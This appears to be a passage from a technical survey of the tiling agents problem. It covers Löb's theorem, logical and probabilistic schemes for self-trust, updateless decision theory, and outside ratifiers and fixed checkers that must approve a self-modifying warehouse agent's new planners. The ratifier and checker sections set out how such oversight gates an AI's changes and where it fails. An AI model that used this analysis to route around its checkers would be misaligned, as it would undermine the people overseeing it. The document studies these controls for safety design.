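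The system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible, because one axiom makes its other axioms assertible and every step of deduction preserves assertibility. It can also prove that its own consistency is assertible. This doesn't violate Gödel's theorem, because the system can't infer from it that it is consistent. Weaver shows that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. It isn't enough for the arithmetic to be consistent, because starting from PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" gives a consistent system that proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

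An agent uses the system through what Weaver calls the box rule, under which an agent that may act on P may also act on "P is assertible". When the machine M learns that its assistant M′ has proved P, or that M itself could prove P, it can infer that P is assertible and act. If M knows that each P(n) is provable, it can infer that "for every n, P(n)" is assertible, and act on that. The rule also covers "P, or P is provable", a case where Weaver's simpler suggestion, that M should act on proofs of provability, failed. M therefore gets the practical benefit of naturalistic trust, reflective trust and coherent quantified belief without ever being able to infer P.

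Delegating actions is harder, because the first agent has to vouch in advance for every judgement the second might make. Weaver notes that the second agent could instead be allowed to prove theorems but not act, which for a self-modifying machine might mean limiting which code it can rewrite. For successors that do act, he introduces an infinite sequence of numbers κ1, κ2, κ3 and so on, each 1 greater than the next. Ordinary whole numbers cannot decrease forever, but they can form any finite part of such a sequence, which is enough to make the axioms describing it consistent.

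The agent M1 acts if it can prove that the action makes its goal assertible κ1 times over, meaning that it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on, that the goal comes about. M2 must prove the same with κ2 in place of κ1, where κ1 = κ2 + 1. M1 knows that M2 will act only on such a proof, and that everything the system proves is assertible. The goal is therefore assertible κ2 + 1 times over, so M1 can activate M2. The same argument lets M2 activate M3.

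But the argument for putting off pressing the button applies here too. M1 knows that M2 will either press the button or have a proof that waiting makes "someone presses the button" assertible κ2 times over. Either way, the statement is assertible κ1 times over, so M1 may wait, and so may every later agent. Weaver's guarantee about false statements does not prevent this, because it covers only ordinary numbers of repetitions and κ1 is larger than all of them.

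### The chocolate problem

Two posts on LessWrong, an online forum, try to achieve tiling with simpler tools. In *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, Vladimir Slepnev describes a program X that has to answer one of two questions. The first is whether it would like some chocolate. The second is whether it accepts another program, Y, as its successor, given Y's source code. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate, and so does every successor it accepts, every successor they accept, and so on. X can ask an oracle whether PA proves any given statement.

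A program that takes the chocolate and refuses all successors is a winner, but it is useless. One that accepts only exact copies of itself is also a winner, but it refuses a copy with one harmless change. One that accepts Y if PA proves that Y is a winner can't accept itself, because of the Löbian obstacle.

Slepnev borrowed an idea from work on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both would do better if they cooperated. Programs that can read each other's source code can use Löb's theorem to cooperate. In the chocolate problem, X might accept Y if PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X would then accept itself, but it would also accept every other program. If X accepts Y and X is a winner, then Y is a winner too, because a winner accepts only winners. So "X accepts Y" implies "if X is a winner, then Y is a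 winner". If PA proves "X accepts Y", it therefore also proves the statement that X requires, so X accepts Y. PA can prove this last implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves "X accepts Y" for every Y.

Slepnev's solution counts the steps a program takes to lose. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X takes the chocolate, and accepts Y if PA proves that, for every n, if X can't lose in n steps, then neither can Y. X can't lose in one step. If PA is sound, the successors it accepts can't lose in one step either, so X can't lose in two. Then its successors can't lose in two steps, so X can't lose in three, and so on. X accepts itself, because the condition is trivial when Y is X, and it accepts every program that PA proves to be a winner. The earlier trick no longer works, because if X accepts Y and can't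 lose in n steps, it follows only that Y can't lose in n − 1 steps, and X's condition requires n.

Slepnev was unsure whether this had anything to do with parametric polymorphism, but the two proofs have much the same structure. Both use induction on the number of steps until failure. In both, people outside the system must supply the premise that the theory is sound. Slepnev also reports a variant from someone named Wei, in which X accepts Y if PA proves that Y takes the chocolate and accepts only successors that X would accept. He found a program that his own version accepts and Wei's refuses.

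James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) returns to the same problem with a different test. Its program, called Bot, tries to prove that there will be a proof of safety for each further successor, rather than proving once and for all that a successor is safe. Call a program good if it takes the chocolate and every successor it accepts is *provably* good in the same sense. Bot takes the chocolate and accepts Y if it can prove that Y is good. To accept itself, Bot has to prove that every successor it accepts is provably good, which is trivial because it accepts only programs it has proved to be good.

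Without the word "provably" in the definition, Bot has to prove that every provably good program is good. For a program that refuses chocolate, such a proof would establish the theory's own consistency, which a consistent theory can't prove. The new definition avoids this step, but we have to assume that the theory is sound to conclude that every successor will actually take the chocolate.

Payor calls the method brittle and credits the idea to a commenter from 13 years earlier. He gives an example of a harmless program that Bot refuses. The program accepts a successor if it can prove that the successor is provably good. To accept this program, Bot would have to infer that a successor is provably good from the fact that it is provably provably good, which it can't do in general. One reader objected that a self-referential definition could have many solutions, so Bot might trust only agents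 that had chosen the same one. The reader withdrew the objection after noticing that, by Löb's theorem, all the solutions are provably equivalent.

The method also works only for goals that consist in never failing. Suppose we use it for the button, and call a program good if it presses the button or hands over to a provably good successor. A program that never presses the button and always hands over to a copy of itself is then good exactly when it is provably good. The statement that it is good is therefore Henkin's sentence, which Löb showed to be provable, so the program passes the test and the procrastination paradox returns.

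### Weaker beliefs and a different kind of trust

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, looks for a solution in the axioms that philosophers and game theorists use to describe knowledge and belief. Löb's theorem applies to belief as well as to proof if an agent can form sentences that refer to themselves, believes every theorem of the logic, can combine its beliefs to draw conclusions, and believes that it believes whatever it believes. Ahrenbach shows that the most widely used logics meet the last three conditions. These logics also assume that knowledge is true or that beliefs are consistent, so they produce contradictions once self-referential sentences are allowed.

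Ahrenbach gives up the last condition, positive introspection. In one of his two replacement logics, an agent believes P only if its beliefs leave open that it knows P. In the other, which is weaker, an agent believes P only if its knowledge leaves open that it knows P. Both kinds of agent can believe something without believing that they believe it. This may describe people well, but it is little help to A1, because a theory as strong as PA can check its own proofs, so positive introspection for provability can't be given up.

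Ahrenbach's treatment of knowledge also leads to a contradiction. In both logics, whatever an agent knows is true, and the agent knows every theorem. Let S be the sentence "the agent does not know S". If the agent knew S, then S would be true, and the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know S. But this is S itself, so S is a theorem, and therefore the agent knows it. This argument, a version of the paradox of the knower, does not use positive introspection. Since Ahrenbach insists that his agents can form such sentences, his solution can work at most for belief.

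*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, another LessWrong post, attributes the obstacle to the definition of trust. In the 2013 paper, one agent trusts another if it can formally prove that the other's conclusions will be true. The post separates an agent's logic, L, from a semantic map, which connects sentences of L to facts about the world. If agent A relies on this map for its own proofs in L, it can also rely on the map for agent B's proofs in L, without having to prove in L that L is sound.

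A commenter on *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* objected that A then in effect reasons in a larger system, L′, which consists of L and the belief that L is sound. A can trust agents that reason only in L, but not agents that also believe L is sound, so it can't trust itself. The author replied that A needs no beliefs about L′, because B acts only on proofs in L.

The reply explains how A can use B's proofs, but the objection still seems right about building successors. If A may act only on proofs in L, it can't approve building B, for the reason that stopped A1. If A may also use the soundness of L, it can approve building B, but B acts only on proofs in L and so can't approve a successor of its own. This is one step of the descending chain from the previous section.

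### The constructions compared

In the table, "trust in equals" combines naturalistic trust (in other agents that reason in the same way) and reflective trust (in oneself).

| Construction | Indefinitely tiling trust | Trust in equals | Coherent quantified belief | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herreshoff's T-n | Yes | No, only in later theories | No | False belief that ZF is inconsistent; procrastination |
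| Fallenstein's sound theories | Yes | No, only in later theories | No | Covers only claims about every time t |
| Parametric polymorphism | Yes | Partly, for one step fewer | No | Agent can't prove that κ > 0 |
| Weaver's assertibility logic | Yes, with nonstandard numbers | Yes, for deciding how to act | Yes, for deciding how to act | Agent can't infer that its goal comes about; procrastination |
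| Slepnev's step counting | Yes, in the chocolate problem | No | No | Needs an oracle for PA |
| Payor's Bot | Yes, in the chocolate problem | No | No | Refuses some harmless successors |
| Ahrenbach's logics | Not addressed | Belief at most | Not addressed | No positive introspection |
| *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* | No | Only in proofs in L | No | Successors can't approve their own successors |

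## Self-trust for agents that reason with probabilities

The agents in the previous section approve a successor only if they can prove that it will succeed, and Löb's theorem limits what they can prove. Practical agents usually act without such proof. The warehouse agent might install its new planner because it is 99 percent sure that the planner meets both clauses of the goal. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for this kind of reasoning, but as Demski and colleagues note, he did not prove that any probabilistic agent would trust a successor of its own design.

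### Why Löb's theorem fails for probabilities

If we replace provability with high confidence, the soundness schema becomes "if I give S a probability of at least 90 percent, then S is true". An agent that can prove this statement for a given S can also prove S, according to a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem.

The statement 0 = 1 is a counterexample. An agent can prove that 0 = 1 is false, so it is practically certain of the negation and knows that it is. If it also knows that its probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 100 percent, it can prove that it gives 0 = 1 a probability below 90 percent. It can therefore prove the conditional "if I give 0 = 1 at least 90 percent, then 0 = 1", which is trivially true because its condition is false, without being able to prove that 0 = 1. The same argument does not work in PA. PA can prove that it proves 0 ≠ 1, but it would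 have to prove its own consistency to conclude that it does not also prove 0 = 1.

Löb's proof fails at line 6, the step from "L is provable" to "it is provable that L is provable". An agent that gives L a probability of 95 percent may be certain that this probability is above 94.9 or 94.99 percent, but not of its exact value. The agent's confidence therefore drops slightly at this step, and because L refers to one exact threshold, even a tiny drop prevents the proof from establishing what L requires.

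### Knowing one's own probabilities

A relative of the liar paradox prevents an agent from knowing its own probabilities exactly. Consider the sentence "You give this sentence a probability of less than 30 percent." If the agent gives it less than 30 percent and knows this, it knows that the sentence is true, so it should give it 100 percent. If the agent gives it 30 percent or more and knows this, it knows that the sentence is false, so it should give it 0 percent.

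Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found that the problem goes away if the agent's knowledge of its own probabilities is very slightly imprecise. In their system, if the probability of a sentence lies strictly between two numbers, the agent is certain that it does. The agent can therefore know its own probabilities to within any margin above zero. It still cannot assign 20 or 40 percent to the sentence above, because it would know which side of 30 percent its probability is on. But it can now assign 30 percent. It is then certain that its probability lies within any range around 30 percent, however narrow, but it does not know whether the probability is slightly below 30. It gives that possibility a 30 percent chance, which is the same probability it gives the sentence.

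MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem, which shows that a language like that of arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. The proof starts with any assignment of probabilities to sentences and considers all the assignments that would describe it correctly. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that at least one assignment describes itself correctly. But the theorem gives no way to calculate this assignment, so no real agent could use it. Fallenstein and Soares noted that the system also runs into the procrastination paradox. Knowing its own probabilities therefore does not by itself give an agent a sound reason to rely on its later self.

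### Trusting one's later beliefs

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical induction in 2016. A computer can carry out the method, but far too slowly for practical use. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and revises them every day. The probabilities are prices in an imaginary market. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, so a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of 70 percent. Simple programs called traders buy and sell shares while a slow process publishes proofs. The method sets prices so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Any pattern in the prices that an efficient program could keep exploiting must therefore eventually disappear.

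The market handles sentences about itself in much the same way as Christiano's system. An example is the series of sentences "on day n, the price of this sentence is below 30 cents", with one sentence for each day n. If the prices stayed clearly below 30 cents, the sentences would all be true, and a trader could profit by buying them. If the prices stayed clearly above 30 cents, the sentences would be false, and a trader could profit by selling them. The prices therefore approach 30 cents.

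A logical inductor also learns to trust the theory it reasons about, but only partly. If PA is consistent, the inductor becomes nearly certain that no PA proof shorter than a million characters reaches a contradiction, even if that limit is replaced by one that grows very fast from day to day. However, its probability that PA is consistent never approaches 100 percent. It therefore has a milder version of PA's problem with coherent quantified belief, since it approaches certainty about every case but not about the general statement.

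An agent can expect its later beliefs to be right on average and still have reason not to trust them. For example, it might give S a probability of 50 percent today but expect to become certain of S if S is false, and certain that S is false if S is true. Its expected later probability for S would still be 50 percent, even though it expects to be completely wrong about S.

A better condition is that the agent now gives S a probability of at least 90 percent, on the supposition that it will later give S more than 90 percent. This resembles the soundness schema, but with confidence in place of proof on both sides. The exact version fails for the sentence "I will later give this sentence less than 90 percent", because if the agent learns that it will later give this sentence more than 90 percent, it knows that the sentence is false.

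Logical inductors satisfy a version with a blurred threshold. Let w be a weight that is 0 if the later probability of S is 90 percent or less, 1 if it is 92 percent or more, and rises steadily in between. A later probability of 91 percent, for example, has a weight of one half. Let t be 1 if S is true and 0 if it is false. Then

*E(t × w) ≥ 0.9 × E(w),*

where E is the inductor's expectation today. In other words, among the cases in which the inductor will later be more than 90 percent sure of S, counted by their weights, S is true at least 90 percent of the time. The inequality holds for any sequence of statements that an efficient program can write out, one for each day, up to an error that shrinks to zero. The blurring means that the inductor never learns exactly which side of the threshold its later probability falls on, so the sentence above causes no contradiction.

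This is progress on reflective trust, because the inductor relies on its later conclusions before computing them. But the guarantee allows any finite number of mistakes and gives no useful bound on when they will end. It also covers only the later beliefs of the same program, whereas the warehouse agent would replace its program and has to choose actions as well as form beliefs.

Turning a logical inductor into an agent that tiles has proved difficult. One natural test is whether the agent expects at least as much utility when its later self makes the next stretch of decisions as when another program does. The mathematics requires a utility function that depends almost entirely on the early actions in an endless sequence. Each later stretch of decisions therefore matters less and less, and the two options have almost equal expected utility even if the later self chooses badly. The comparison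 is informative only if we magnify the difference as the stakes shrink. Another difficulty is that if no trader can quickly calculate what the other program would do, traders can't find the right sentences to bet on, so nothing corrects the agent's mistakes about those sentences.

### Updateless agents

Demski and colleagues instead study agents that maximize expected utility, and mostly set aside how the agents get their probabilities. A policy is again a table of observations and actions, and a self-modifying action overwrites some of its entries. Their definition of trust, which they also want to apply between people and AI systems, requires less than A1's proofs did. These agents leave their later selves alone unless they expect to gain by interfering.

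The agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything about its situation. Suppose someone who can predict the agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average, so an ordinary agent would rewrite itself to follow that policy if it had the chance. Without the rewrite, it would refuse to pay after seeing heads, because paying would then only lose it money. A UDT agent already pays after heads, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

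Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, chooses each table entry separately, picking the action with the highest expected utility for that observation under the agent's initial probabilities. This can go wrong when the best choice for one entry depends on another. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second try. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the chance that it presses green on the other try is less than one in three, UDT 1.0 picks red. UDT 1.1 avoids this by choosing the whole table at once.

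Theorem 1 concerns UDT 1.1 and assumes only Policy Fairness, the condition that a policy's expected utility depends on the agent's outward behaviour and not on how it thinks. Under this assumption, a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification. It can always get the same results by behaving as the modified agent would, without modifying itself.

The authors find this result unsatisfying because the agent settles every future action in one enormous calculation. It therefore never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't predict, which is the situation the Vingean principle is about.

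UDT 1.0 is more promising because it decides each entry without having worked out the others. A UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action if Policy Fairness and a further assumption, Policy Coordination, both hold (Theorem 2). Policy Coordination is the assumption that if some other policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then each of that policy's actions, considered separately, also looks at least as good as the agent's own action for the same observation. The theorem needs this assumption because of cases like the button game, where an agent stuck on red would do better by pressing green on the first try and overwriting its second entry with green, which earns it $10 instead of $5. But as the paper points out, Policy Coordination comes close to assuming that the agent already believes its decisions are good, which is what a theory of self-trust should explain.

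### A tiling theorem for agents that can't predict themselves

Theorem 3 also concludes that a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action, but the agent now has to reason about how it makes decisions. The theorem has five assumptions:

- Limited Self-Modification: each self-modifying action overwrites exactly one table entry. It can't overwrite its own entry or insert another self-modifying action.
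- Fine-Grained Fairness: a self-modifying action has the same expected utility as an action that looks the same from outside, supposing that the other entry already contains the new action.
- Faith in Joint Argmax: suppose the agent knows only that one entry contains its part of the best pair of actions for two observations, without knowing which action that is. By choosing well at the other observation, it still expects at least the full value of the best pair.
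- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the action that looks best for one observation by itself is also part of the best pair.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0 for every observation, although it need not know which actions this will produce.

An invented example shows how these assumptions fit together. At noon the warehouse agent stacks parcels either at the front or at the back. When the truck arrives in the evening, it loads them either in batches or all at once. The agent expects the following utilities, which are made up for this illustration:

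| | Evening: batches | Evening: all at once |
|---|---|---|
| Noon: front | 80 | 60 |
| Noon: back | 70 | 50 |

At noon the agent can also choose a self-modifying action M, which stacks the parcels at the back and overwrites the evening entry with "all at once". Let V(x) be the expected utility of the noon action x, and V(x, y) the expected utility of x supposing that the evening entry is y. The proof compares M with ordinary actions in six steps.

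1. V(M) = V(back, all at once) = 50. By Fine-Grained Fairness, M is worth the same as stacking at the back if the evening entry already says "all at once".
2. V(back, all at once) ≤ V(front, all at once) = 60. The best noon action for that evening entry is at least as good as the one M takes.
3. V(front, all at once) ≤ V(front, batches) = 80. The best pair is at least as good as any pair that includes loading all at once.
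4. V(front, batches) ≤ V(front, evening part of the best pair). By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent still expects at least 80 if it knows the evening action only by this description.
5. V(front, evening part of the best pair) = V(front, best evening action by itself). By Action Coordination, the two descriptions pick out the same action.
6. V(front, best evening action by itself) = V(front). By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent is already certain that its evening entry is the best evening action by itself, so supposing this changes nothing.

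M is therefore worth 50, while simply stacking at the front is worth at least 80. The agent could also stack at the front and overwrite the evening entry with "batches", but that is worth 80 too, so it has no reason to prefer this rewrite. The theorem does not rule out the rewrite when the two are tied, however.

Because of Limited Self-Modification, the proof can deal with just two entries at a time. In steps 4 to 6, the agent never needs to know that it will load in batches. The agent relies on its evening choice because of how it will make that choice, as the Vingean principle requires.

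Unlike the agents in the logical constructions, this agent does not have to prove that its own beliefs are true. It calculates expected utilities from its own probabilities, so it could satisfy all five assumptions and trust itself just as much even if its beliefs were badly mistaken. Theorem 3 gives the agent a reason not to tamper with its decision procedure, but it is not evidence that the procedure is safe.

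### How much the assumptions take for granted

Faith in Joint Argmax is the most questionable assumption. Suppose that at noon the agent has not worked out what it will do in the evening and thinks both actions are equally likely. It then values stacking at the front at only 70, the average of 80 and 60. But it values stacking at the front and forcing the evening entry to "batches" at 80, so it prefers to rewrite itself. The agent can undervalue its evening choice in this way even if it is certain that it will choose the best action.

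Faith in Joint Argmax excludes this case by requiring the agent to know how good its choice will be before it knows what the choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They admit that the assumption almost violates the Vingean principle. The agent could compare two evening actions at noon, but it can't do this if the evening planner searches through millions of plans.

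The Limited Self-Modification assumption is also restrictive. A new planner would change what the warehouse agent does in a huge number of situations, so a theorem about one-entry changes does not cover it. The authors expect they can weaken this assumption considerably, but not remove it. A learning agent could never fully test a modification that changes its behaviour forever, because at any time it would have seen only some of the consequences.

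An even bigger problem for self-improvement is that the agent in Theorem 3 already expects to choose as well as possible. The warehouse agent, by contrast, wants a new planner because its old one misses good plans. Theorem 3 explains why an agent satisfied with its own decisions would not change how it makes them, but not how a limited agent could recognize a better way of deciding. If safeguards followed from the agent's goal and beliefs, the agent would have no reason to remove them, which would help keep them in place. But the theorem does not cover a quantilizer's restraint, because a quantilizer does not maximize expected utility.

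The paper calls its results "mathematical sketches" and identifies another weakness. The proof uses expected utilities inside other expected utilities, so the agent must assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Christiano's system could make this rigorous, but its probabilities are uncomputable.

Logical induction is computable, but it does not fit easily with UDT. A UDT agent acts on its initial probabilities, and a logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost arbitrary because it has done almost no computation. A commitment that looks good under those probabilities might be foolish. The goal is for the agent to benefit from its later reasoning unless it has a good reason to ignore it.

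A version of the coin problem illustrates this. The coin may be biased, and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias and pay if the chance of heads is below 10 in 11. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. Ideally, a limited reasoner would treat the results of its own thinking the same way, but nobody has worked out how to make a logical inductor do this.

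A limited agent's beliefs also change as it thinks for longer, even if it observes nothing new, so its policy has to depend on its complete state of belief. UDT needs a probability for every such state the agent might be in. But at any time a logical inductor has assigned probabilities to only finitely many sentences, and a sentence that lists all those probabilities is much longer than any sentence in that set, so it has no probability yet. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat extended the inductor's probabilities to these longer sentences, so that each day's change of belief looks like an ordinary response to evidence. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this extension, together with some further conditions, would lead to a more realistic tiling theorem.

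### Allowing for error

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of unreviewed notes written by one person in 2026, tries to extend Theorem 3 to an agent that undervalues its future choices. The notes replace Faith in Joint Argmax with a weaker assumption that allows step 4 to fall short by some amount ε. The proof uses the assumption only once and its other steps are equalities, so the error stays the same. The conclusion is then that no self-modifying action is better than the best ordinary action by more than ε. For the agent that values stacking at the front at 70, ε is 10, and forcing itself to load in batches is better by exactly 10. To cover every possible rewrite, ε must be as large as the agent's worst error about any entry that a rewrite could change.

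The notes also allow for errors in Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure, which add to ε in the same way. They then consider an agent that faces the same decisions repeatedly and compares its estimates with the rewards it gets. Under further assumptions, its average error over all rounds so far approaches zero, and so does its average preference for rewriting itself. The agent can still make large errors, as long as they become rare enough. An occasional late truck would be tolerable, but a single bad rewrite could send a robot into an aisle with a person in it.

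This result follows if the decisions do not depend on each other too much. For example, the agent's noon choice must carry no information about its evening choice, and one noon action must be best whatever happens in the evening. The result also holds without these assumptions if the agent commits to trying every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, though less and less frequently. The agent can learn the value of a rewrite without carrying it out, because by Fine-Grained Fairness it can behave for one round as the rewritten agent would and see what happens.

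With this alternative, however, the agent also has to keep trying harmful combinations. The proof holds only if the average reward for each combination stays constant, so it doesn't cover a mistake that permanently damages the warehouse. Such exploration is reasonable when mistakes are minor and reversible. Yudkowsky's original reason for wanting proofs was that a bad change could be catastrophic, and in such cases the agent would need some other way to learn which actions to avoid.

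The result in the notes is still restricted to one table entry, and its proof assumes that the old and new versions of the agent share a single set of probabilities. A successor that did its own learning would have its own probabilities, so the proof would no longer apply. The notes suggest that *Communication & Trust*, a September 2025 manuscript by Demski, might help. The agent could tell its successor which facts it must learn accurately and get a commitment to do so, instead of predicting what the successor will do. Nobody has yet turned this into a theorem, so the result does not cover a warehouse agent that writes a separate program and starts it on another machine.

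## What an outside ratifier solves and what it leaves unsolved

Neither the logical constructions nor the probabilistic theorems give the warehouse agent a complete justification for installing its new planner. External ratification leaves the decision to a ratifier. A short argument suggests that this avoids the Löbian obstacle:

1. The obstacle arises only when a system has to assert that its own reasoning is sound in general.
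2. An agent does not have to assert this if something else approves its changes.
3. Therefore, an agent avoids the obstacle if something else approves its changes.

Premise 1 is wrong about when the obstacle arises. Löb's theorem applies to theories, and two separate machines can reason in the same theory. In Weaver's example, machine M could not act on an unchecked report from its assistant M′, even though M′ was a separate machine.

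It doesn't help either if the other machine reasons in a stronger theory. Suppose that T proves "if U proves P, then P" for some theory U, and that T also proves that U includes everything in T. Then T proves "if T proves P, then P", so by Löb's theorem it proves P. The obstacle therefore arises whenever a reasoner has to infer that statements are true from the fact that a theory at least as strong as its own proves them, even if that theory belongs to another machine.

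Premise 2 holds only if the agent may propose changes without justifying them. A1 may not, because it must prove that an action leads to G before taking it, and submitting a planner to a ratifier is an action that may lead to the planner being installed. A1 needs a ratifier only if it can't prove that the planner is good. It then has to prove that whatever the ratifier accepts is good, and if the ratifier relies on proofs in T, this again requires the soundness of T. The designers can solve this by letting A1 submit anything without a proof. A1 then avoids the obstacle because the ratifier has to justify the change instead.

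### Three proposals before one ratifier

Suppose the ratifier reasons in PA with extra axioms that describe the warehouse. For simplicity, consider only the clause about people, and call a plan safe if following it never brings a robot into an occupied aisle. The ratifier accepts a change to the planner only if PA with these axioms proves that every plan the agent then carries out is safe. The old planner meets this standard because it tests each route against the clause before using it.

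The agent first proposes a faster way to sort the day's orders. The old routine compares every order with every other. The new one splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges the results. The proposal includes a proof, by induction on the length of the list, that both routines return the same result for every list. The agent will therefore carry out the same plans as before, so the ratifier accepts the change without working out any sorted lists, as the Vingean principle requires.

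This proposal passes because its proof is about lists and does not involve provability. More ambitious changes can pass this way too. If a new planner finds routes by an unfamiliar method but tests each one against the clause and discards those that fail, PA can prove from the planner's code that no untested route gets through. Fallenstein and Soares expect a self-improving system to leave most of its architecture unchanged most of the time, and a ratifier of ordinary strength may be enough for many such changes.

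Next, the agent proposes a planner whose plans are small programs that tell the robots how to react to their sensors. Nobody can test such a plan on every possible series of sensor readings, because a series can be of any length. The new planner instead searches for a PA proof that the plan is safe. If it finds one, it carries out the plan, and otherwise it uses the old planner's route. From the code, the ratifier can prove this:

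*For every plan b that the new planner carries out, either b is the old planner's route or PA proves that b is safe.*

The old planner's routes are safe, so the ratifier only needs to show that if PA proves b is safe, then b is safe. But Löb's theorem prevents it from showing this for every b, so it rejects the new planner for the same reason that A1 could not approve A0. Running the ratifier on another computer, or having different people write it, would not change this.

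Fallenstein and Soares divide the case for such a successor into parts. They allow for some probability that the boundary between the agent and its environment breaks down, so that the new code no longer controls what happens. They then assume the agent can prove that the change would be at least as good as its present default if the successor always used its own default. The agent must still prove that the successor's actions are at least as good as the successor's own default, and only this part requires the soundness schema.

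In general, a ratifier also has to rule out a successor that does nothing, since a planner that never produces a plan would meet a requirement to produce no unsafe plans. In Fallenstein and Soares's design, the default prevents this by giving the agent something to do if it finds no proof. In Weaver's version, the first agent must also prove that the second will take some action. He points out that this may be trivial if a slow method of reaching the goal is already known and the second agent only has to look for a faster one. Otherwise, the designers could redefine the goal so that an exhaustive search that finds nothing counts as acceptable.

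Finally, the agent proposes to replace the ratifier. The new ratifier also reasons in PA and applies the same standard, but it searches for proofs more effectively, so it would accept some good planners that the present one refuses because it can't find a proof in time. The present ratifier can prove that PA proves the safety of every planner the new one would accept, but it can't conclude from this that those planners are safe, so it refuses its replacement.

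The result is different if the new ratifier provably gives the same verdict as the present one on every proposal, only faster. The present ratifier can't prove that every planner the new one accepts will be safe, but it can't prove this about the planners it will accept itself either. It should accept the replacement if the designers require proof only that a new ratifier is no worse than the present one, but not if they require proof that it will never accept anything unsafe. The weaker standard allows exact copies and provably equivalent versions, but not a ratifier that reaches new verdicts.

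The ratifier would accept any change if we loosened the standard to call a change acceptable when it is safe or when PA proves that it is acceptable. By this definition, PA proves of any change that if PA proves it acceptable, then it is acceptable. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that every change is acceptable.

### A stronger ratifier

A ratifier that reasons in PA+1, which consists of PA and PA's soundness schema, can infer that b is safe from the fact that PA proves it, an inference that PA could not make. It therefore accepts the planner that acts on PA proofs. It can also accept a new ratifier that reasons in PA, but the new ratifier would refuse planners that the old one accepted. It can't accept another ratifier that reasons in PA+1 and searches for proofs differently, because that would require the soundness schema of PA+1.

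| Proposal | Ratifier in PA | Ratifier in PA+1 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster sorting, with a proof of equivalence | Accepts | Accepts |
| Planner that acts on PA proofs | Refuses | Accepts |
| Ratifier in PA with a new search method | Refuses | Accepts |
| Ratifier in PA+1 with a new search method | Refuses | Refuses |

The ratifier in PA+1 can go on approving planners forever, as long as nobody replaces it. The descending chain of agents ended because each agent had to approve its own successor, and each approval used up a level. If every planner reasons in PA and the same ratifier approves them all, no levels get used up, so the planners can keep improving without reasoning in ever weaker theories.

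This works only if the ratifier has to prove no more than that a planner's plans are safe until the next accepted change, which it can do. To prove that they would stay safe after that, it would have to establish that every change it will accept later is safe, and therefore that PA+1 is sound. The designers believe that PA+1 is sound, so they can conclude for themselves that every period between changes will be safe and that no robot will ever enter an occupied aisle. This reasoning fails for goals that require something to happen eventually, because each planner could leave the work to the next, as in the procrastination paradox.

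Having two ratifiers approve each other would avoid leaving one unapproved, but it makes both inconsistent if approval means proving that whatever the other proves is true. Suppose ratifiers T and U approve each other in this way. For any statement P, U proves "if T proves P, then P". T can check this proof, and since T proves that U's theorems are true, T also proves "if T proves P, then P". By Löb's theorem, T then proves P. Since P could be any statement, T is inconsistent, and the same argument applies to U.

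### Ratifying acts and ratifying rules

A ratifier that reasons in PA will not approve a planner that acts on PA proofs, but the planner can still be useful if it has to submit each plan and its proof before acting. The ratifier then only has to check a finished proof, which Löb's theorem does not prevent.

Ratifying a rule means accepting in advance everything the rule will permit, such as every plan the planner will ever find a proof for, whereas ratifying an act means accepting one plan whose proof already exists. Weaver draws much the same distinction between giving permission for a particular action and giving an agent "general permission to delegate".

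If every act has to pass a fixed checker, nothing inside the system has to prove that the checker's theory is sound. But the robots will carry out any plan that PA and the warehouse axioms prove safe, so people in the warehouse still depend on that theory being sound. The designers assumed it was when they connected the checker to the robots, and the system never tests this assumption. If one axiom is that the sensors detect everyone in an aisle, but the sensors miss someone who is crouching, a plan that harms that person can still have a valid proof.

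The assumption has therefore moved from the agent to the designers, but nobody has proved it. Moving it can still help. Designers have reasons to believe that PA is sound, even though no agent can turn those reasons into a PA proof. They can also examine one small, unchanging checker more easily than each of the increasingly clever planners that use it. The warehouse axioms are more doubtful than PA, but people can inspect the sensors and correct an axiom that turns out to be false.

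Checking every act has drawbacks, though. The checker needs a complete proof, so it can't accept a short argument that a very long proof exists. The robots have to wait while it works, and the checker has to stay in place for as long as the system runs. If the agent opened a second warehouse, it would need another checker there, and someone would have to decide whether to give that checker control of the robots, which means ratifying a rule again.

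The designers can combine the two kinds of ratification. A ratifier in PA can't prove that everything a new planner does will be safe, but it may be able to prove from the code that the planner sends every plan to the checker and has no other way to move the robots. This is an ordinary statement about a program, so the ratifier doesn't need the soundness schema to prove it. The designers could require this proof before installing a planner and have the checker test each plan for safety. The planner could then change in any other way, but the checker and its connection to the robots would have to stay as they are.

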